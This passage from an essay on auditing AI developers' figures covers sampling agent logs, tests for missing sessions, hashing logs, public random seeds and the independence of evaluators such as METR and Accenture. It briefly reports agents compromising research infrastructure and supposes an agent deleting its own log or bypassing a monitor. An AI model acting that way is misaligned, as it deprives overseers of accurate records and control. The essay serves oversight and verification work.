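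An auditor who uses one procedure for more than one purpose has to achieve the objective of each. This is easy to overlook when a single model reads the log once and produces both a list of suspicious sessions and an estimate of the AI-led share. The assurer would want the model to flag too many sessions for the list, since a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes to check. But false alarms in one direction would bias the estimate of the share, and the assurer would have to correct for them with a random sample.

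The amendments also cover electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company altered it or the controls that should have prevented that. For agent logs, an example is a cloud provider's record of computing use, which might reach the assurer only as a file that the developer exported. Getting the record directly from the provider would be better.

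## Records missing from the log or withheld from the assurer

A sample from an agent log can reveal wrong entries but not missing ones, because a session that nobody logged can't be selected. OpenAI's usage metrics, for example, leave out some coding-agent use because the company's tools change quickly. If the missing sessions resembled the logged ones, the gap would lower the reported agent-hours but leave shares and success rates about right. They may well differ, though, because researchers who adopt a new tool early probably also hand the most work to agents.

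Another of OpenAI's figures shows how a partial record can mislead. On 7 August, the company restricted where its new Astra model could run because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Anyone with only the Astra records would have concluded that much of the reinforcement learning had stopped. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

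### Starting from a different record

To look for missing entries, auditors reverse the direction of the test. The assurer draws an event from an independent record and checks whether the log contains a matching session. Agents leave traces in several places:

| Independent record | Missing sessions it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the servers that run the model | Sessions on any tool that uses those servers | Sessions on models hosted elsewhere |
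| Jobs on the computing clusters | Sessions that started an experiment or training run | Sessions that only read or wrote files |
| Merged code changes | Sessions whose code the developer kept | Sessions whose work the researcher threw away |
| Bills from a cloud provider | Large blocks of unlogged computing time | Activity in the developer's own data centres |

The record of model requests is probably the most complete, because an agent has to call a model at every step. Bills are much less detailed, but another company produces them. This independence matters because if one piece of software collects both the agent log and the job records, an outage will remove the same sessions from both, and an assurer comparing them will find nothing wrong.

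Agents could also cause a gap. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. An agent with such access might be able to delete its own log or prevent the software from writing one. The assurer should therefore prefer a record kept on a system that agents cannot change.

Suppose the invented developer's clusters ran 4 million jobs under agent accounts during the quarter. The assurer draws 2,000 of them at random and finds a matching session in the log for 1,940. The other 60 have none, so an estimated 3% of all the jobs, or 120,000, are missing from the log. The Poisson upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7%, or just under 150,000 jobs.

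Before counting a job as missing, the assurer has to rule out other explanations, such as the job receiving a new identifier after a crash or a person starting it from an agent's account. When agents work under their researchers' accounts, the cluster's records don't show which jobs should have an agent session. The assurer would then have to sample from all jobs and ask the owners of those without a matching session how they started them.

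The 3.7% limit applies to jobs, not hours. If the missing jobs lasted ten hours on average and the others half an hour, the 3% of jobs without an entry would account for 38% of all job hours. If the missing jobs lasted three minutes, they would account for 0.3%. An assurer who wants a limit on missing hours should sample hours from the cluster's records, as in monetary-unit sampling. This also avoids the method's weakness in detecting understatement, because a 100-hour job missing from the agent log still counts as 100 hours on the cluster.

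The share of jobs missing from the log doesn't show what share of sessions is missing, because one unlogged session may have started hundreds of jobs and many sessions never start one. To test the 26%, the assurer could group the model servers' requests into sessions and sample from those. If that test also gave an upper limit of 3.7%, up to 384,000 sessions could be missing on top of the 10 million logged. Even if every label in the log were correct, the true AI-led share would then be about 25.0% if AI led none of the missing sessions and 28.7% if it led all of them.

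The cause of the gap may matter more than its size. If 52 of the 60 unmatched jobs came from one new tool, the developer could recover that tool's records and the assurer could repeat the test. If the jobs came from 40 different tools, the logging system would need more extensive repairs.

A reverse test can also check Anthropic's claim that all of its agents' actions pass through the online monitor. If the assurer drew 3,000 commands from the machines' own records and found a monitor verdict for each, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of commands bypassed the monitor. In a month with a billion actions, up to a million could still have gone unmonitored.

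### Planting test sessions

Phone companies check their bills by having machines place calls of known length and comparing each call with the charge. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom requires larger phone companies to have an independent body approve their metering and billing systems against numerical limits on errors. There seems to be no equivalent standard for agent logs.

An assurer could test an agent log in much the same way. With the developer's permission, testers start 300 agent sessions through ordinary accounts and record when each begins and ends. After the quarter closes, the assurer looks for all 300 in the log. If they are all there, the assurer can be 95% confident that the log omits no more than 1% of such sessions. The testers' notes also provide correct durations, and the testers can follow scripts that make it obvious who led the work. The developer then removes the test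 sessions from its totals, although 300 sessions in 10 million would make no visible difference.

The timing of the tests matters because logging failures tend to come in bursts. If the logging system stopped once in the quarter, for eight hours, and testers started 300 sessions at random times across the quarter, there would be a 66% chance that at least one started during the outage. If they ran all 300 on one afternoon, they would very likely miss it.

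The people who run the logging system should not know which sessions are planted as tests, or they could handle those sessions with special care. A more serious weakness is that testers can only plant sessions through tools they know about. If a team runs agents through a new program that it never connected to the log, no planted session will go through that program. The model servers would still receive the program's requests, so the reverse test could find them, and planted sessions can't replace that test.

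### Sessions missing from both records

Independent records have gaps too. Capture-recapture estimates how many sessions are missing from both the log and the independent record. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some fish in a lake, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

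If one record contains *A* sessions, the other contains *B*, and *M* sessions appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *A* × *B* / *M*

For example, on one day the agent log contains 100,000 sessions and the model servers' record contains 90,000, with 85,500 in both. The log includes 95% of the sessions in the servers' record. If it also includes 95% of the sessions missing from the servers' record, the true total is 100,000 / 0.95, or about 105,300. The two records together contain 104,500 different sessions, so roughly 800 are missing from both.

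The formula assumes that whether a session appears in one record is independent of whether it appears in the other. This is often false for software. Suppose another 20,000 sessions ran that day on a tool connected to neither system. None of the three counts would change, so the estimate would still be 105,300, although the true total would be more than 125,000.

Differences between sessions can also break the assumption. In this example, both records include every long session but only half of the short ones, and each record misses short sessions independently of the other:

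| | Long sessions | Short sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| In the agent log | 50,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| In the servers' record | 50,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| In both | 50,000 | 12,500 | 62,500 |
| Estimate | 50,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group, but its estimate from the combined counts is 10,000 too low. Separating the sessions by length corrects the error here, but an assurer can only separate them by characteristics that are in the records.

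Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the two systems' clocks disagree and the assurer fails to match 2% of the 85,500 sessions that are in both records, the estimated total rises from 105,300 to 107,400. The estimated number of sessions missing from the log rises from about 5,300 to 7,400, an increase of 40%.

A third record, such as merged code, can show whether two of the records tend to miss the same sessions, but it can't reveal sessions that all three miss. An assurer should treat a capture-recapture estimate as a reason to investigate rather than an upper limit, because no sample size corrects for a false independence assumption.

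### Freezing the log before the draw

A developer with a complete log could still influence the result by changing the log after learning which sessions the assurer has selected. Locking the log before the draw prevents this. The developer could also influence which sessions the assurer selects, which a public random draw prevents.

To freeze the log, the developer copies it and computes the copy's hash, a short string of characters that changes if any character in the copy changes. The developer gives the hash to the assurer, or publishes it, before anyone draws the sample. The hash has to cover the full contents of every session. If it covered only session numbers and labels, the developer could rewrite a selected session before handing it over, and the hash would still match.

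The developer can prove that one session is unchanged without revealing the others. It can hash each session, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash is left. For 10 million sessions, this takes 24 rounds. To prove that a selected session was in the frozen log, the developer supplies the session and the 24 hashes that connect it to the final one.

Freezing the log shows only that nothing changed afterwards, so a developer that expects an audit could delete embarrassing sessions the day before the freeze. Computing a new hash every day leaves much less time for this, because a developer would have to hide a session before that day's hash is computed. Some logs will arrive late, for example because a machine lost its connection. The assurer can put these in a separate list with its own hash and sample them separately, since they are more suspect than the rest.

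### Public random seeds

A computer generates random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sample, so whoever chooses the seed can control which records are sampled. Suppose 5% of the invented developer's labels are wrong and the developer knows which ones. A random sample of 300 would have a one in 4.8 million chance of containing none of them. But if the developer could choose the seed, it could try several million seeds within minutes and give the assurer one that produced a sample with no wrong labels.

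Colorado deals with this problem in its election audits by having each county commit to its list of stored ballots and its record of how the machines counted them before officials draw the audit sample. State officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed. Anyone can enter the seed into the published formula and check that the officials are examining the right ballots.

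An assurer could copy this almost exactly. The assurer would join the seed to the number 1, hash the result, treat the hash as a very large number and divide it by 10 million. The remainder, plus one, is the position of the first session to check. Joining the seed to the number 2 gives the second session, and so on. Instead of rolling dice, the assurer could use a number from a public randomness service, such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreement would have to name the exact minute in advance, or someone could wait for a number that suited them.

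The developer must freeze the log before the officials or the service produce the seed, which the assurer then uses to calculate the sample. If the seed came first, the developer could work out which positions the assurer would check and put only correct sessions there.

Once the seed is public, the developer knows which sessions the assurer will read and could coach the researchers who worked on them before any interviews. Elections largely avoid this problem. To prevent coaching, the assurer could keep part of the seed secret until the interviews are over. It would give the developer a hash of the secret part beforehand, so that the assurer could not choose a different number later.

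### When the developer withholds a selected session

A developer may refuse to show some of the selected sessions because they contain unreleased methods or customer data. Under the PCAOB's rule for tests of controls, each of these sessions would count as a deviation. Under International Standard on Auditing 530, an auditor testing amounts must similarly treat a selected item as a misstatement if there is no other way to check it. Election auditors also treat a ballot they can't find as evidence against the announced result.

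If the assurer draws 300 sessions and finds no wrong labels, the upper limit on the deviation rate is 1% at 95% confidence. If the developer withholds 15 of them and the other 285 are clean, counting the 15 as deviations gives an upper limit of about 7.7%. Leaving them out would give 1.1%. That figure would be valid only if the withheld sessions were no more likely to have wrong labels than the others, and the developer chose which ones to withhold.

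With a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the developer could withhold up to eight of the 300 sampled sessions and still pass if the rest were clean. Monetary-unit sampling allows fewer withheld sessions when the sample is small. In the earlier plan with 60 selections from 5 million agent-hours, the assurer would count a single withheld session as entirely wrong. This would raise the upper limit on the error from 250,000 hours to about 396,000, so the total would fail.

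The assurer can usually see a withheld session's label even if it can't read the session, so the 7.7% does not mean that the AI-led share could be wrong by 7.7 percentage points in both directions. If 9 of the 15 withheld sessions are labeled "led by AI" and 6 are not, the share could be overstated by at most three percentage points or understated by at most two, before allowing for sampling risk. The best estimate of the share then lies between 23% and 28%.

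Under the PCAOB's rules for tests of amounts, the auditor does not have to examine missing items if counting them all as wrong would leave the conclusion unchanged. Otherwise, the auditor should look for other evidence and consider whether the reason the items are missing suggests fraud. If the same rules are applied to labels, an assurer with a tolerable rate of 10% could leave the 15 sessions unread, because the sample passes even with all 15 counted as wrong.

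The developer could withhold fewer sessions by letting the assurer read them on its premises without taking copies. It could also black out the secret details, such as the settings of a training run, and leave the conversation between the researcher and the agent readable. A reviewer can often tell who chose the next step without knowing what the step was for. If the blacked-out parts leave the reviewer unable to decide, the session still counts as a deviation.

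The developer could also name its secret projects before freezing the log. If these projects accounted for 400,000 of 10 million sessions, the assurer could sample from the other 9.6 million and state that its conclusion doesn't cover the excluded 4%. Because the developer announces the exclusion in advance, it can't choose what to exclude based on what the sample contains. But the exclusion could still hide the most important work, since a developer's most secret project may also be the one where agents do the most.

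### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the most detailed recent example of an outside organisation working with internal records that it could not fully publish. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its results on 5 November. METR requested evidence on particular questions instead of drawing a random sample, and it received most of what it requested.

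According to the summary quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of training compute and efficiency, the company's spending on running agents, staff surveys, and counts of code changes. It also read internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously and interviewed about 15 key employees. Several of these records could support the reverse tests described above. For example, if an agent log showed flat activity in a month when spending on agents doubled, an assurer would have good reason to look for missing sessions.

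In a small number of cases, Anthropic declined to give METR relevant material that Anthropic considered too sensitive, and the interviews covered an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and the withheld material might have changed it again. With a random sample, an assurer could count the withheld items as errors and calculate a new limit, but there is no similar calculation for evidence that an evaluator requests item by item.

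Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages, kept much more from the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a tradeoff.

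McCandlish's argument is reasonable for redacting descriptions of which research methods work best, but less convincing for redacting numbers that reveal little about method. Outsiders can't judge how many redactions fall into each group. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether important findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

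METR may also depend indirectly on the companies it assesses. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator that expects to need this access again has some reason to avoid a dispute over redactions. This doesn't show that METR held anything back, and McCandlish says METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

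METR estimates that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The estimate depends partly on records that are not public. METR found a speedup of 1.9 times on a combined index of benchmark scores, while Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

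Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place such models on a timeline using the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa adds that the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Similarly, the upper limit from any audit sample takes the list of records as given, so it does not account for records left off the list.

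Responses can also be missing from staff polls. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. One person's speedup is not the same as a whole company's, and people who found the model less useful may not have voted.

On the same day, METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on both the public version and a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The two versions differed on how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speedup at "not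 yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher factor plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

To report a difference like this, an assurer needs a contract that lets it publish how many sessions it drew, how many the developer withheld and how many failed, without the developer's approval. The developer could still redact the contents of individual sessions. If it could also veto the counts, it could present a sample of 300 with 15 sessions withheld as a clean sample of 285, and readers would see an upper limit of 1.1% instead of 7.7%.

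## What an assurer could state after combining the samples

After three tests, the assurer of the invented developer has these results:

| What the developer claims | Best estimate | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million agent-hours (tolerable overstatement 5%) | 2.1% too high | At most 8.6% too high |
| AI led 26% of sessions | 23% | Between 20.9% and 25.1% |
| The log is complete | 3% of compute jobs have no session in the log | At most 3.7% have none |

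It would be a mistake to dismiss the overstatement of agent-hours because the sample contained only two bad sessions, with five wrong hours between them. One of the sampling experts whom Christensen and colleagues surveyed had seen audit teams that failed to project an error because it looked small in the sample, overlooking that the projection plus sampling risk might be material.

The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the projected errors from all their samples together. Here the overstated hours and the jobs missing from the log might cancel out. Removing the projected 104,000 overstated hours leaves about 4.9 million hours. If 3% of the true hours were missing from the log, the true total would be about 5.05 million, within 1% of the reported figure. But the 3% is a share of jobs, not hours, so the assurer would need a sample of hours from the clusters' records before offsetting the two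 errors.

Missing records also limit what the assurer can say about the AI-led share. Suppose a test of the model servers' requests showed that up to 3.7% of sessions were missing from the log. The AI-led share of all sessions could then be as low as 20.1% if AI led none of the missing ones, or as high as 27.9% if it led all of them. The reported 26% is inside that range, so the assurer cannot say that AI led fewer than 26% of all sessions. The assurer can still say that the developer's labels overstate AI's share of the logged sessions.

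### Joint confidence

Each of the three statements in the table comes from a method that gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is therefore at most 15%, so the three together have at least 85% confidence. This rule, the Bonferroni inequality, holds however the errors are related. If the three tests were independent, the minimum would be 0.95³, or 85.7%, which is only 0.7 percentage points higher.

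To reach 95% for all three together, the assurer can divide the 5% risk into three equal parts of 1.67%. The Poisson factor for a sample without errors rises from 3.00 to −ln(0.05/3), or about 4.09, and a clean sample of agent-hours needs 82 selections instead of 60. Applied to the samples already drawn, the stricter level widens every limit:

| Result | 95% for each statement | 95% for all three together |
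|---|---|---|
| Overstatement of agent-hours | At most 8.6% | At most 10.8% |
| AI-led share of logged sessions | 20.9% to 25.1% | 20.4% to 25.6% |
| Jobs with no session in the log | At most 3.7% | At most 3.9% |

None of the three findings changes. The reported 26% is still too high for the logged sessions, and the agent-hours still fail.

Joint confidence matters more as developers publish more figures. If an assurer tested 20 independent figures at 95% confidence each, the chance that all 20 statements were right could be as low as 36%. Reaching 95% for all 20 together would raise the factor to 5.99 and double the size of a clean sample to 120 selections per figure.

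Whether the assurer needs joint confidence depends on what it signs. A 95% statement about agent-hours is enough for a reader who uses only that figure. But if the assurer signs one sentence saying that all the published figures are fairly stated, an error in any of them makes the sentence wrong, so the confidence has to be joint. Joint confidence is also needed if a newspaper picks the most striking of 20 results, because that result is more likely than the others to be a product of chance.

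### Correcting, extending, qualifying or declining

The developer could correct the AI-led share to 23% and publish the margin of 2.1 points beside it, but an assurer who certified that figure would be checking its own estimate. It would be cleaner for the developer to improve its labelling program, relabel the log and submit the new figure to a fresh sample. Nobody can correct the agent-hours until the developer finds and removes the customer sessions.

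The assurer could also extend the sample of agent-hours. If it had planned from the start to use the betting method, it could continue past the 60th selection. Otherwise, it could draw a separate second sample and add the risks. If each sample has a 5% chance of passing a bad total, the two together have at most a 10% chance, so the assurer would have to report 90% confidence instead of 95%.

If the developer won't correct a figure and further work doesn't resolve the issue, the assurer has to modify its conclusion. International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, which covers assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, provides three ways to do this. In a qualified conclusion, the assurer accepts the information except for a stated problem. In an adverse conclusion, it states that the information is materially wrong in a way that affects the whole. In a disclaimer, it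 gives no conclusion because it could not get enough evidence and the possible effects are both material and widespread.

An adverse conclusion on the agent-hours would be a mistake, because a true overstatement well under 1% could also have produced this sample. The assurer lacks enough evidence, so it should qualify its conclusion or disclaim one. For the AI-led share, however, the assurer has found an error of between 0.9 and 5.1 points. If the tolerable error were half a point and the developer insisted on 26%, an adverse conclusion on that figure would be justified. If the tolerable error were three points, the best estimate of the error would be exactly at the limit, and the assurer would probably ask for a larger sample.

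Separate conclusions would tell readers more than a single one on all three figures. In a sentence each, these are statements that the assurer could and could not sign:

| Subject | Could sign | Could not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | "At most 8.6% of the recorded agent-hours should not have counted, at 95% confidence." | "The reported 5 million agent-hours are correct to within 5%." |
| AI-led share | "By the published criteria, AI led between 20.9% and 25.1% of the logged sessions, at 95% confidence." | "AI led 26% of the developer's research." |
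| Completeness | "At most 3.7% of the jobs run under agent accounts have no session in the log, at 95% confidence." | "The log contains every agent session." |

The sentence about agent-hours is true, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the total is 8.6% too high, so the assurer should print the best estimate of 2.1% next to it. A regulator could use the sentence about the AI-led share to tell whether AI led more than 20% of the logged sessions, but not whether it led more than 25%, because the range extends slightly above 25%.

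### When other evidence lowers the sample size

A financial auditor rarely relies on one sample alone. The PCAOB gives a formula for how other evidence reduces what the sample has to achieve:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk, the chance that an error as large as the tolerable limit goes undetected after all the work. IR, inherent risk, is how susceptible the figure is to such an error if there are no controls. CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's own controls miss the error. AP is the chance that the auditor's other checks miss it, such as comparing the total with an expected amount. TD is the chance that the sample misses it, which for a statistical sample is one minus the confidence level. Rearranging the formula gives the risk that the auditor can allow in the sample:

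TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

Suppose the assurer of the agent-hours wants an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at the maximum of 100%. If it believes that the developer's controls would miss a 5% overstatement half the time, and that a comparison with computing bills would then also miss it half the time, TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 20%, so the sample needs only 80% confidence. The Poisson factor falls from 3.00 to 1.61, and the number of selections falls from 60 to 33.

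The first three columns below follow the PCAOB's table. The last column gives the size of the clean sample needed at each level of risk for a tolerable overstatement of 5%.

| Controls miss the error (CR) | Other checks miss it (AP) | Allowable sample risk (TD) | Selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 47 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 33 |
| 30% | 50% | 33% | 22 |
| 30% | 30% | 55% | 12 |

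If the auditor put CR at 10% and AP at 50%, their product would already be 5%, and by the formula the sample might not be necessary. The PCAOB warns that the model is not meant to include every factor. The model treats the risks as independent and non-sampling risk as negligible, and assumes that no control is completely effective.

An assurer could reasonably use the formula in a first audit of agent logs. Software records session times automatically, and the assurer can compare total hours with cluster records, token counts and bills from cloud providers. An inflated total would escape detection only if it agreed with all of them. Relying on the sample alone would ignore this evidence, and audit firms adjust for such evidence. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues accepts 30% confidence for a test of amounts when other checks are effective and both inherent and control risk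 are low.

The same firm requires 95% when risks are significant, control risk is high and other checks are ineffective. A first audit of a new logging system looks closer to that case, because nobody has a record of how often the system's controls fail. The 50% in the example is a guess. If the controls and the other checks would each miss the error 90% of the time, a sample with a 20% risk would leave an audit risk of 16% instead of 5%. The checks also may not be independent, since a faulty clock or a lost connection can corrupt both the log and the cluster records. The invented developer's log has already failed one test, because 3% of jobs had no session in it.

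The likely savings are a reason to be cautious about reducing the sample. Reducing it from 60 sessions to 33 saves less than five hours of reading at ten minutes per session. The formula saves much more on very large samples. Testing whether a monitor misses harmful actions less often than one in 47,000 would take about 76,000 clean decisions instead of 141,000, which saves nearly 1,100 hours at one minute per decision. But other evidence is weakest for this kind of test, because no bill or cluster record shows whether a command was harmful.

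An assurer should therefore set CR and AP at 100% in the first quarter, test the controls during that quarter, and reduce the agent-hours sample later if the controls work. The formula would not have changed the failed sample's result, because even at 80% confidence, two errors in 60 selections give an upper limit of about 276,000 hours, or 5.5% of the reported total, which is above the tolerable 5%.

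### How long the review would take

The reviewers spend almost all of their time deciding who led each session. The estimate below uses a working assumption of ten minutes per session, with 30 minutes as a pessimistic alternative. It allows the same time for investigating each unmatched job and twice as long for sessions where the two reviewers disagree.

| Work | Number | Hours at 10 minutes | Hours at 30 minutes |
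|---|---|---|---|
| Practice sessions, two reviewers | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| Reference labels, two reviewers | 1,000 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements, one adjudicator | 80 | 27 | 80 |
| Durations of sampled sessions | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Jobs with no session in the log | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | | 397 | 1,190 |

One person would need between 10 and 30 working weeks, so a team of four could finish within two months. The estimate leaves out interviews with researchers, the software that matches jobs with sessions, and time spent negotiating access. The assurer should time the 50 practice sessions and replace the ten-minute figure with the measured time, because a four-hour session with hundreds of steps could take far longer to understand than a short one.

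Making all three statements with joint 95% confidence would take more work. Splitting the 5% risk equally among them while keeping the 2.1-point margin on the AI-led share would take nearly 1,500 labelled sessions instead of 1,000, or about 180 extra hours. Giving 3 percentage points of the risk to the AI-led share and 1 point to each of the other two tests would lower the requirement to about 1,230 labelled sessions. A clean sample of agent-hours would then need 93 selections instead of 82, which adds only about two hours.

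At an illustrative $300 an hour, the total in the table comes to between $119,000 and $357,000 a quarter.

### Assurance of social media figures

Social media companies faced similar questions earlier because they also publish figures from logs that nobody can read in full. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess its content-moderation metrics for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the metrics fairly by the stated criteria and that its controls over them were well designed and effective.

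The criteria limit what this conclusion means. Meta's figures depend on its own definitions of hate speech and other banned content, so a correct count does not show that the definitions are good. Some of the metrics are also estimates. Meta estimates how often people see banned content by sampling views and having reviewers label what appeared in them, so an assurer has to test both the sampling and the labels. A developer's AI-led share would also depend on the developer's own definitions and on estimates from labelled samples.

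Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their legal duties, including the duty to publish reports on content moderation. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the report must explain why the auditor could not examine something. An auditor can therefore give a negative opinion on one duty without judging every number the platform publishes, whereas an assurer of AI figures would have to give a conclusion on the numbers themselves.

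### METR's review of a staff survey

A larger sample does not help when the question is badly designed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated the small number of responses a minor issue and the design of the most important question a significant one.

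That question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. Surveying 1,600 people would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

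The number of responses still matters. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random from a large staff and all had ticked the lowest box, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Five of the 16 actually gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

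METR thought that following up only with those five could push the result towards lower risk, although it saw no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. An audit sample can be biased in the same way if an assurer rechecks only the labels that reviewers marked as wrong. This removes false alarms but not the errors that reviewers missed, so the deviation rate can only fall. A fair recheck has to include some of the labels that reviewers accepted.

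The survey's title also presented it as a test for a particular risk level, and the survey described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do. Telling reviewers of agent sessions that the purpose of their review is to confirm the published 26% could influence them similarly.

Assurers of AI figures could copy the form of METR's conclusion, which separately rated the reasoning, the clarity of the evidence and METR's agreement with each claim. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. It based this agreement partly on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during months of public use. For the invented developer, an assurer could similarly agree that AI led more than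 a fifth of the logged sessions, but find the developer's labels inadequate to show it.

METR did this review under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. An audit sample would be of little use on those terms, because readers could not know how many unfavourable conclusions a developer had suppressed.

### Accenture and the other evaluators

Accenture, a consulting company, is the closest to an audit firm among the evaluators that Anthropic has announced. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture's work as evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Testing a published figure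 against a random sample of records is a different task, but evaluators with this kind of access could do it if their contract included it. According to Anthropic, no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or an average of at least $50 million a quarter. The labelling and other reviews described above would cost less than 1% of one company's investment.

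Accenture's independence is harder to establish. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Direct payment alone does not disqualify an assurer, since companies also pay their financial auditors. The larger concern is that the two companies do other business together. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

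More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies. The arrangement with Accenture appears not to meet that condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or be financially or operationally dependent on it. Accenture might meet that standard, because it has many other clients. But it sells services built on Claude, so it still has some reason to avoid a damaging conclusion about Anthropic.

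The Digital Services Act is more specific. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, must commit not to sell them for 12 months afterwards, and must not charge a fee that depends on the result. A similar rule for AI figures would also need to cover joint sales, because Accenture's commercial interest comes largely from selling Claude-based services to other businesses.

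An assurer's publication rights could matter as much as its independence. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. At the highest level, they also have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have this access, while Anthropic's other evaluator partnerships are at an early stage and have more limited rights.

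An assurer would need at least the middle level to publish how many records failed. It would probably need the highest level to check that the list of sessions was complete. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits even at the highest level. If sampled sessions contained such material and the assurer could not judge them, it would have to count them as withheld.

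OpenAI's terms would make it harder to test who led a session. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, but a condition quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

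Such conversations may be the only evidence available to an audit of the AI-led share about planning done away from the computer. If an interview showed that a researcher had worked out the whole approach beforehand, an assurer under Apollo's terms might be unable to use the interview to change the session's label publicly. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something, so an assurer with the same right could at least report how many labels this affected.

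Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors has access to the company's internal Slack. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Anthropic's sources for the 26% included Slack messages. If OpenAI published a share based on the same kind of records, assessors without access to Slack could not sample them.
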